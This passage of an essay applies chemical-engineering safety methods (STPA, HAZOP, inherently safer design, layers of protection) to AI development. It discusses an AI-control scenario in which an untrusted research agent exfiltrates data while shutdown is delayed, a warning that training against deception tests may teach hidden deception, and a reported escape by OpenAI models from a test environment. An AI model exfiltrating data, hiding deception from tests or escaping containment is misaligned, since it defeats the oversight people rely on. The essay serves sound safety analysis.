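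A separate team of STPA practitioners, each with over ten years' experience, then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well, though it could ask questions about the plant that arose from its analysis. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made. The HAZOP team had given too little attention to missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands from several controllers, and operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do.

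Both teams were expert and neither had seen the answer, so the test avoided the usual flaw in such comparisons. But it covered a single plant, and one where the HAZOP team had already missed something important. Such an example can show that STPA catches things HAZOP misses, but not how often, or what an STPA team would miss that a HAZOP team would have caught. Finding that out would require plants chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Leveson co-wrote the STPA handbook with John Thomas, who is apparently the Thomas listed as an author on the 2022 study. Leveson does call for more comparisons in the process industry, including of cost, and describes HAZOP as "very powerful".

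The result is still suggestive for a plant full of software, because the missed problem was an interaction between two pieces of equipment that could each have passed inspection. An AI service is nearly all software and people, so more of its problems would probably be interactions of this kind.

### An STPA of an AI company

AI developers have mostly looked for hazards less formally. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method. This fits the Oxford group's finding that the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of risks.

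Mylius tried STPA on a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the scenario, an AI company uses one of its own models as an agent to run research experiments. The agent can read valuable code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The sketch is part of research on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to defeat them.

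In the first step, Mylius listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, and chose one of each to follow. The loss was the company's intellectual property, and the hazard was the agent sending sensitive data outside. The control structure had 14 parts, including the developer who sets the agent's tasks, programs that rate how suspicious its work looks, a human auditor, and the team that can shut down the whole deployment. Mylius then applied the four questions to each command. For the shutdown command, the team might fail to stop the agent when data is leaving, stop it when nothing has happened, act too late, or keep it off longer than necessary.

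Mylius described in detail how the delay could happen. In one scenario, the team notices an attempt to send data out, but the company is racing to finish a piece of research, so it keeps the agent running and monitors it more closely. It does so because the security staff don't have the authority to insist, managers underestimate the damage, and everyone believes that extra monitoring will be enough. In another scenario, a software bug makes a safeguard fail, and no one has provided a way to check that it worked. In a third, the human auditor comes to trust the agent more than its work justifies.

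STPA gives the analyst a place to record commercial pressure, though an experienced manager could probably have named it without a diagram, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA would find it. In a control structure, the analyst has to write down who gives the command to shut down a deployment, on what information, and who can overrule them. In a list of technical safeguards, "shut down the deployment" is a single line that looks complete without those details.

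The exercise is weak evidence that STPA finds more than the companies' workshops do. It had no second team for comparison and no later incident to check the results against, and it started from a sketch that was never meant to be complete. Mylius recommends a pilot inside a company, in which one or two people would analyse a single threat and weigh their findings and the cost against the hazards already on file. Google has done something similar for the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose removal "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Thomas also co-wrote the report on that work, so much of the favourable evidence about STPA still comes from people close to it.

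STPA has a clear advantage for AI over most methods designed for accidents, because analysts can use the same diagram without knowing whether a command went wrong by mistake or on purpose. It also makes updates easier, since if the company replaces the monitoring program, analysts can trace which hazards depended on it and which parts of the safety case to rewrite.

### Guide words for machine learning

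*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for machines that contain a trained component. Its example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with its cameras and steers itself in. The method, called HILLS, divides the analysis into three levels: the vehicle as a whole, the process of building the machine-learning component, and the inside of the component.

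At the top level, the old guide words worked much as they do for a pipe. "No action" from the vehicle could leave it drifting erratically in the current. The cause might be a camera that sends no data, and a remedy might be a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, the researchers redefined some words, so that "less" and "more" referred to amounts of data. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people can't label) and "perturbed" (for data that an outside attacker has altered). Chemical studies had not needed a word for such tampering.

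HAZOP was harder to apply inside the component. Qi and colleagues treated groups of network layers as nodes, with purposes such as extracting features from the image or detecting objects. That was reasonable for a vision system whose engineers could say roughly what each stage was for, but nobody can say in advance what the fortieth layer of a large language model is supposed to do, so there is no design intent against which to identify deviations. The researchers also had difficulty connecting the levels. Their rule linked hazards that shared a guide word, and they admitted that it fails whenever two experts choose different words for the same thing. They chose HAZOP over STPA partly because it is easier to carry out and explain, which is still a good reason when either method would work.

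### A HAZOP of granting access

Much of what an AI company does to contain a dangerous capability is ordinary administration, and the guide words from the bleach plant apply to it unchanged. Suppose a developer keeps a model with strong cyber capabilities off general release and offers it to approved organisations that defend computer networks. One node is the step that grants access. Its intent might be to give named staff at an approved organisation use of the model within three working days, for one approved purpose, until a stated date. All the entries are invented.

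| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No access | The only reviewer is on leave | Approved staff wait, and some borrow a colleague's login | Weekly list of open requests | Name a deputy reviewer |
| More access | Administrator copies the settings of an earlier customer | Customer can use functions nobody reviewed | Second administrator checks the form | Compare live settings with the approval every day |
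| Less access | Filters block work the company approved | Customer presses for all the filters to come off | Support desk | Write a procedure for narrow exemptions |
| Reverse: company withdraws access it meant to keep | Automatic fraud check suspends the account | Hospital's security staff lose the model during an attack | Customer can telephone | Staff the telephone line at night |
| Someone other than the approved person has access | Employee leaves the customer but keeps the login | Company doesn't know who is using the model | Yearly review of users | Have the customer confirm its list monthly, and close accounts it doesn't confirm |

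"No access" and "less access" both affect safety. People who can't get their own login share one, and a customer whose legitimate work keeps failing will lobby to have the filters removed. A security specialist asked to list threats would probably start with the last row and might never reach these two, which look like matters for customer service. HAZOP covers operability for this reason, since operators in chemical plants also find ways round equipment that gets in their way.

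The method works here because somebody can write the intent down and an auditor can compare it with the records. At the next node, the model answers the customer's question, and the intent is that it should help defend networks without giving serious help to an attacker. Here the study would be little more than brainstorming. The chair can still say "more help" or "other than help", but the team can't state the limit, since the same explanation of a software flaw may help both defenders and attackers. The team also can't list the causes, because no one at the company can trace how the model will reach its answer.

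### Whether general AI can have a specification

Byrnes (2026) makes a general argument from this difficulty in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes, now a safety researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe that had to work inside the sun's corona. The essay replies to OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering professions and write a specification hundreds of pages long.

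Byrnes describes how engineers work when their products must not fail. They know exactly what the product should do in every situation they care about, and they know which situations it will meet. They also have a model that predicts the product's performance from its components' tolerances, and it firmly predicts that the product will work. They then test the product to collect measurements, because they learn little from a pass alone. A hundred readings that match the model's predictions suggest that the model hasn't left anything out.

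Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos instructions for running a cloud computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. Such an AGI would be very valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of, which also means nobody could specify its actions beforehand.

Byrnes concludes from this that engineering standards should be kept. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it reached the corona, and the first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power would also have to behave well the first time. Byrnes regards deep understanding and quantitative testing as the bare minimum for such a system and thinks nobody is close to having them. A usable specification would presumably describe the AGI's motives, and no one knows how to write or check such a specification.

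MIRI's reliability engineer reaches much the same view from the industrial side. Refineries have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their processes, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer also warns that developers who train a model until it passes a test for deception may be teaching it to deceive better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Like Byrnes, the engineer thinks the danger from superintelligence is extreme and wants an international agreement not to build it yet, but the point about hidden failures also applies to much weaker systems.

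Several readers replied to Byrnes that engineers can specify what must never happen instead of everything a system should do. One pointed to the law, which forbids Bezos from doing certain things and leaves the rest open. Byrnes had anticipated this objection. A clever AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find the gaps, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit instead, a single line saying "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody can yet design a system that reliably obeys in either way.

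That is a good answer to prohibitions that the AI itself has to interpret, but a weaker one to another reader's version, which draws on Leveson's work: name the unwanted outcomes, find the system states in which they become possible, and keep the system out of those states. If being struck by lightning is unacceptable, then being outdoors in a thunderstorm is already a failure. For AI, the constraint can apply to the agent's surroundings. A company can require that an agent holding secret code has no internet connection, and a network engineer can check this without a theory of the agent's goals. But the constraint fails if the agent can get through the barrier, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment in July.

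A third reader suggested a switch, isolated from any network, that could cut the power to a data centre. The switch is simple enough for reliability engineers to analyse fully. But someone still has to decide to use it, and Mylius's delayed-shutdown scenario shows how a company could fail to do so even if the switch worked perfectly.

Others proposed narrower tasks. One reader argued that making a model 99.99 per cent reliable at a narrow task could be a big part of the solution even if it didn't solve every problem with AI, just as vehicle engineering doesn't solve every problem with vehicles. Byrnes compared this to a car that has passed its tests on a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on the track but 10 per cent reliable, or not reliable at all, on a fast road in cold rain. Engineers can extrapolate from the track to the road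 only if they understand the car well enough to predict how rain will affect it.

This objection matters more when the developer can't keep the conditions of use close to those of the test. The developer can largely do so for a model that sorts access requests into three categories, with a person reading every approval, but not for an agent that works unsupervised for weeks in other companies' systems. A success rate from the laboratory is weak evidence of what that agent will do. Byrnes is thinking mainly about AGI, but the problem begins well before that, as soon as customers use a model in ways its developer hasn't tried.

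### Where the method fits

HAZOP suits steps whose intent an AI company's staff can write in a few sentences that an auditor could check. These include granting and ending access, copying model weights from one server to another, suspending an account, switching a filter off for an approved experiment, and passing a warning from the night shift to someone with the authority to act. Because such steps are numerous and dull, a method that forces people to look at every line is worth the effort. HAZOP suits the capability tests themselves only partly. A team can usefully ask what happens if the testers use "less" computing time than planned or a version "other than" the one for release, but it can't use guide words to find out which abilities it forgot to test for.

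STPA is a better choice than HAZOP when several programs and teams send each other instructions, as in Mylius's scenario, though the evidence for this is limited. Neither method can predict how a general model will behave in an untested situation.

A team can still include the model in its study by treating harmful behaviour as a cause it doesn't have to explain. Chemical engineers do this with fire. They size a tank's relief valve for the case where flames engulf the tank, without predicting who will start the fire or when. Similarly, a HAZOP team can write "the agent tries to send data out" in the cause column and then ask whether the safeguards would hold. But the engineer can calculate how much heat a fire will put into the tank and how much vapour the valve must pass. The AI team would need an upper limit on what the agent can do, but capability tests establish only the minimum it can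 do.

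## Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

A developer could get closer to such an upper limit by keeping the dangerous ability out of the model. Chemical engineers call this inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding safeguards around it. Trevor Kletz, an engineer at Imperial Chemical Industries, set out the idea in a lecture published in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

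The 1974 explosion at Flixborough prompted engineers to study seriously how to remove hazards instead of guarding against them. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that only a little of the cyclohexane in such a plant reacted on each pass, so the operators had to keep recirculating the rest. The plant therefore held a large stock of flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, which turned to vapour and spray when it escaped. Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* blames the accident mainly on a badly engineered bypass pipe, but adds that a smaller stock, a cooler liquid or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe.

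The gas that escaped at Bhopal ten years later was an intermediate, which the plant stored for convenience. If the plant had used the gas as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Within a year of the accident, many companies had reduced or eliminated similar stocks.

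### Four ways to shrink a hazard

Hendershot (2012), in *Inherently Safer Design*, lists four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material. A long, thin tube can sometimes replace a large reaction vessel. If the tube breaks, its width limits the leak, and someone can stop the leak by closing a valve. Kletz cites an estimate that a pipe five centimetres across could, in theory, carry 20,000 tonnes a year.

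Substitution means using something less hazardous. For example, a waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Then there is no acid to spill, and operators can't overdose the water because excess gas doesn't dissolve.

Moderating means using a hazardous material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions, for example by diluting or refrigerating it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the early example of dynamite, which Alfred Nobel made by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid so that it was safer to handle.

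Simplifying a plant means removing parts and steps it doesn't need. Kletz describes two valves on different floors that took two people to operate. Moving one valve next to the other removed the risk of the two people misunderstanding each other.

Engineers prefer these strategies to added safeguards because a safeguard can fail when it's needed. A water spray puts out a fire only if something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn avoids both problems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that European machinery rules also require manufacturers to try to remove a hazard before adding protection against it. The preference makes even more sense where someone is trying to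 cause harm, because a saboteur who disables an alarm still can't release chlorine if the plant has none.

A design is only safer with respect to particular hazards, and Hendershot warns that any change made to reduce one hazard will affect others. For instance, keeping smaller stocks means taking more deliveries. Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of chlorine a year, and one delivery in 10,000 ends with the whole container emptying through a bad connection (the figures are invented). The plant should expect such a leak once every 2,000 years with 20-tonne deliveries and once every 100 years with one-tonne deliveries. The average amount leaked is the same, 10 kilograms a year. The smaller deliveries are still better if a one-tonne cloud wouldn't reach the nearest houses, but the workers who connect the hoses face leaks twenty times as often.

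Kletz never proposed banning large stocks, and he accepted that alternatives would often be impossible. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one, as in Hendershot's example of gasoline, which has to burn to work as a fuel.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI research pays too little attention to designing hazards out. The main exception is work on training data. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of words of text, so a developer can try to minimise a dangerous capability by removing the text that produces it.

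The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers filtered the text using a list of terms from about 24,000 papers on biology relevant to weapons. The stronger of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the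 computing used for training.

The researchers used a published set of multiple-choice questions to measure harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they discarded the questions that other models could guess without reading them. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline.

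The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Without filtering, a customer who adapts a model for honest reasons could remove its protection by accident.

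The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defenses the team tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information at once. The study covered only one subject and one model size, and none of its models was competitive with others of that size.

In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself is more cautious, conceding that 300 million tokens of further training is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with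 suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the dataset they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Protein models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and these data are mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins than the smaller ones did, and almost none of their ability with other proteins. But restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

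### Filtering by the word

Dropping whole documents is wasteful, because a dangerous passage may be only a few lines in a harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on the remaining text.

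On medical licensing questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The largest model trained on data with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although earlier work on offensive text had suggested that a model must know bad material to recognise it.

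The factor of 7,000 and the $80 cost of restoring the knowledge don't conflict, because they measure different things. Rathi and Radford's figure measures how far behind the model is after general training, in which medicine is a small part of the material. Someone restoring the knowledge can skip that training and concentrate on the missing subject. The gain was smaller in Rathi and Radford's own fine-tuning test, where their best filter took 13 times as many tokens to undo as a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

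Developers may be able to make filtered-out knowledge even harder to add back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up on medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone.

### Narrower models and removable modules

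In AI, substitution would mean using a narrower model for the task. A company that wants a model to sort access requests doesn't need one with knowledge of virology. But narrow models aren't always safe. Protein models perform a small range of tasks, yet Maiwald and colleagues consider them a substantial risk because they could help design dangerous pathogens. A good substitute has to lack the knowledge that makes the original hazardous.

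Training a separate frontier model for each group of users would be far too expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper method, which Anthropic and AE Studio developed together and published in July 2026. The method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but the training mostly changes the virology neurons and often leaves the general ones frozen. Virology knowledge therefore collects in one module, which the developer can later delete.

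Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, first tested this on children's stories, deleting topics such as aliens. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four dual-use subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as never training on it, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as after filtering. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. GRAM also removed knowledge better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, a condition closer to what a developer would face with real data.

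The researchers measured how well the models predict text, but did not directly measure what the models can help a person do. They have not worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model it offers to the public.

GRAM removes the hazard only if the developer deletes the module from every copy it releases or stores. If the full model stays on a server with the virology module switched off for most customers, the knowledge is still there, like a chemical held behind a closed valve. Anyone who stole the full weights would get the module too.

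Filtering can also shift risk elsewhere, as extra deliveries do. A vaccine researcher whose questions the filtered model can't answer may move to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. Filtering then lowers the first developer's risk but may not lower the total. Capable alternatives are available. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

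### Fewer tools and fewer permissions

Moderating a model means using it under milder conditions without changing its capability. A developer might run an agent without internet access, stop it after an hour, or have a person approve each step. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a less obvious version for hosted models that makes use of the weakness they found. The developer would filter dual-use knowledge out of the model, keep that knowledge in a separate library, and connect the library only for trusted users.

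These measures are weaker than Nobel's. A careless owner can't switch off the inert solid in a stick of dynamite, but an administrator can give an agent internet access in a minute, and the restriction doesn't carry over to a copy of the weights. Most limits on tools, autonomy and access, however useful, are therefore closer to added safeguards than to inherently safer design.

Simplifying means giving a system fewer parts and permissions. There is little research on this in AI, although *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) advises companies to consider carefully what their agents may do and what information may flow between them. If an agent has, say, ten tools, it could use 1,023 different combinations of them, which is more than a safety team can study. With four tools there are only 15, and a team could go through those in an afternoon. When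 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, they moved from machine to machine, so each unneeded connection was another possible route.

The developer still has to find out which permissions the agent needs. If it removes one that staff rely on every day, they may give the agent somebody's personal login instead, making the system more complicated and harder to monitor.

### Limits of filtering

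Filtering requires telling dangerous text from useful text, which is hardest in cybersecurity. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives programming as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, since strong coding skills are highly valuable and also help with attacks. Even if a developer removed every document about hacking, a model that reads code well may still find security flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question. The GRAM experiment included cybersecurity but showed only that a fairly small model became worse at predicting text on the subject.

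Results for scientific knowledge are better but inconsistent. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can come from almost any text.

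A model may also recover knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *ViroBench* (2026) tested a genetic model that had trained on no viral sequences and found it highly competitive at classifying viruses, probably because animals and plants carry remnants of old viruses in their genomes. An emptied chlorine tank doesn't refill from traces in the pipes. The protein study is somewhat reassuring, because removing one family of viruses mostly affected performance on that family, and the models didn't readily infer it from the others. But those models only predict sequences. A model that can reason through a problem for hours has more ways to work out what was removed, and none of these studies tested one.

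Filtering also has to come before training, so an AI developer has to decide what to remove before it knows what the model will be able to do. Similarly, Hendershot writes that the best opportunities to remove hazards from a chemical plant come early in research, before anyone has settled on the chemistry. Casper and colleagues note that developers may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and that correcting it could mean starting again. Managers may hesitate for that reason. Kletz describes a compact distillation machine that could halve equipment costs but found few buyers, because the saving was small compared with the cost of a whole project and nobody wanted to risk a delay.

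It is uncertain whether any of this holds for the largest models, because the language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Within that range the trend is encouraging, since both Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found that filtering set larger models further back relative to unfiltered ones. But the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller filtered ones, and absolute ability is what matters to someone trying to make a weapon. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

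### Open-weight models

Despite these limits, filtering matters most for open-weight models, because they have so few other protections. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the weights stays out until somebody adds it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks careful selection of training data among the strongest protections for such models, though it also recommends other layers of protection. Amodei, writing on Anthropic's website in July 2026, called GRAM-style modular training a promising way to make open weights safer.

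According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so a dangerous capability that a company now keeps behind access controls could soon be in a model that anyone can download.

Filtering would protect best against novices. A novice using an unfiltered model only has to get past its refusals, which other people may already have removed. With a filtered model, somebody has to find the right data and retrain the model. But only one person has to do this, because if that person posts the altered weights, every novice can download them. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data, which would make retraining harder for the first person.

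A developer can test how much protection filtering provides by attacking its own filtered model before release. The attack should be at least as well funded as a serious outsider's, and, as with any capability test, the result is only a minimum for what an attacker could recover. If the developer's staff can restore the removed knowledge for $100, the developer should make its safety decision as if the model had never been filtered.

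## Layers of protection and the arithmetic behind them

When a company can't remove a hazard, it has to add safeguards and decide how many are enough. Chemical engineers decide this by counting layers of protection, which are safeguards that can each stop an accident sequence regardless of what the others do.

A petrol storage tank has several layers of protection. While a pipeline fills the tank, the ordinary control system measures the level and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full enough. If the control system fails, a high-level alarm sounds and an operator stops the flow. If the operator doesn't respond, an automatic shutdown system with its own sensor closes a second valve. (A pressurised vessel would also have a relief valve, which opens automatically if the pressure gets too high.) The remaining layers work after the petrol has escaped. A wall around the tank holds the spill,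 the site's fire crew responds, and the public emergency services warn or evacuate the neighbours.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes, until the vapour exploded. British regulators then asked companies with similar tanks for a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates accident frequency from the frequency of the initiating event and the probability that each layer fails. Specialists from the Health and Safety Executive and its laboratory reviewed the analyses and found that much of the work was poor. Their reviews are good evidence about LOPA because they cover ordinary companies and consultants using the method under pressure.

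### Which safeguards count

*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives the four tests that a layer must pass under BS EN 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. The layer must be specific, meaning that it is designed to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event. It must be independent, so that no single cause can disable both it and another layer the company counts. It must be dependable, so its designers must have dealt with both random failures, such as a worn part, and systematic ones, such as a software error present in every copy. It must also be auditable, so that somebody can check regularly that it still works.

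Many of the fuel companies counted measures that fail these tests. They often listed an "independent alarm" and described the level sensor and the siren, but not who would respond or how that person would stop the flow. Because a siren can't stop the flow by itself, the layer also includes the operator and the valve or pump, and its failure probability has to cover all of these parts. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), an earlier review of 15 studies, found that one company had divided its accident frequency by five because it trained its staff, and by another two because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers suggested deleting both reductions.

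### The calculation

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. If the layers are independent, the accident frequency f is the frequency of the initiating event, f₀, multiplied by the PFD of each layer:

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Suppose, using invented figures, that a control fault overpressurises a vessel about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator fails to respond properly to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The vessel should then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 10⁻⁵ a year, this is ten times too often, so the company needs one more layer with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or lower.

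AIChE's *LOPA* explains that analysts deliberately use round, order-of-magnitude estimates and assess one pair of cause and consequence at a time. A vessel that could burst for five reasons therefore needs five calculations. If each result is exactly on target, the vessel as a whole is at five times the target, which is easy to overlook when the results are on five separate sheets.

If the extra layer is an automatic shutdown system, engineers specify how reliable it must be by a safety integrity level.

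| Safety integrity level | PFD | Divides accident frequency by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel in the example needs a level 1 system, but this result depends on where the alarm gets its reading. If the alarm runs through the control system, the company can't count it in an accident that begins with a control system failure, because that failure could also disable the alarm, as the faulty meter in the bleach plant did to the high-flow alarm. Without the alarm, the frequency is 0.001 a year and the company needs a level 2 system. The standard also doesn't let analysts assume that ordinary controls fail less often than about once in eleven years or reduce the risk more than tenfold, whatever the supplier claims.

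### Hidden failures and proof tests

A relief valve can rust shut without anyone noticing. To find such hidden failures, engineers run proof tests, in which they activate the safeguard to see whether it works.

Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily, and after a time t it is about λt, where λ is the rate of hidden failures. Over a whole test interval τ the average is half the final value:

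average PFD ≈ λτ/2

The approximation holds as long as λτ is small. If a valve sticks about once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and the company tests it every year, the average PFD is 0.01. If the company tests the same valve only every five years to save money, the average PFD rises to 0.05.

Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the average PFD is also the fraction of time the safeguard is in a failed state. A PFD of 0.01 means an average of three or four days a year without protection, and nobody knows which days. In one of their examples, a component goes through about 56 yearly tests before one finds a failure. Staff at a site with only one such component could work there for a whole career without learning how reliable it is, while those at a site with 25 would see a failure about every two years, enough to build up a record.

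Multiplying the average failure probabilities of two valves can also underestimate the chance that both have failed. If a crew tests both valves on the same day, both are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. The average chance that both have failed is then (λτ)²/3, whereas multiplying the two averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low. Changing only the schedule, so that the crew tests the valves alternately, half an interval apart, reduces the chance to 5(λτ)²/24, about 38 per cent less than with same-day tests.

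### Failures that layers share

This still assumes that the valves fail for unrelated reasons. In practice, layers are often only "almost" independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) gives the typical cases, in which the layers have separate components but rely on the same compressed air, electricity or cooling water. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several safeguards together.

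The simplest model assumes that a fixed fraction of each layer's failures, β, comes from a cause that disables both. If each layer has a PFD of p, the chance that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and a tenth of the failures shared, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. The company that multiplied the two PFDs would have expected 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the total comes from the shared failures, so adding a third layer with the same weakness only reduces the probability to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction reduces it to about 1 in 1,700 without new equipment.

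Engineers need data to choose β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used data from operating experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, which they wrote for the petroleum industry. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a common cause failure from the coupling factor, the reason it affects several components at once. If two sensors drift because a technician calibrated them wrongly, the root cause is the faulty calibration and the coupling factor is that the same technician calibrated both.

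Under strict LOPA rules, a company gets no credit for a layer that shares parts with another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) treats this as too pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still gives some protection, and full credit as too optimistic. The fuel companies were mostly too optimistic. In one study that Chambers and Pearson reviewed, one operator read the tank gauge and a second checked the level by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator a one in a thousand chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together tend to trust each other's readings, so a second check may add little. Human factors specialists already regarded one in a thousand as a very low error rate for one operator.

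### Bhopal

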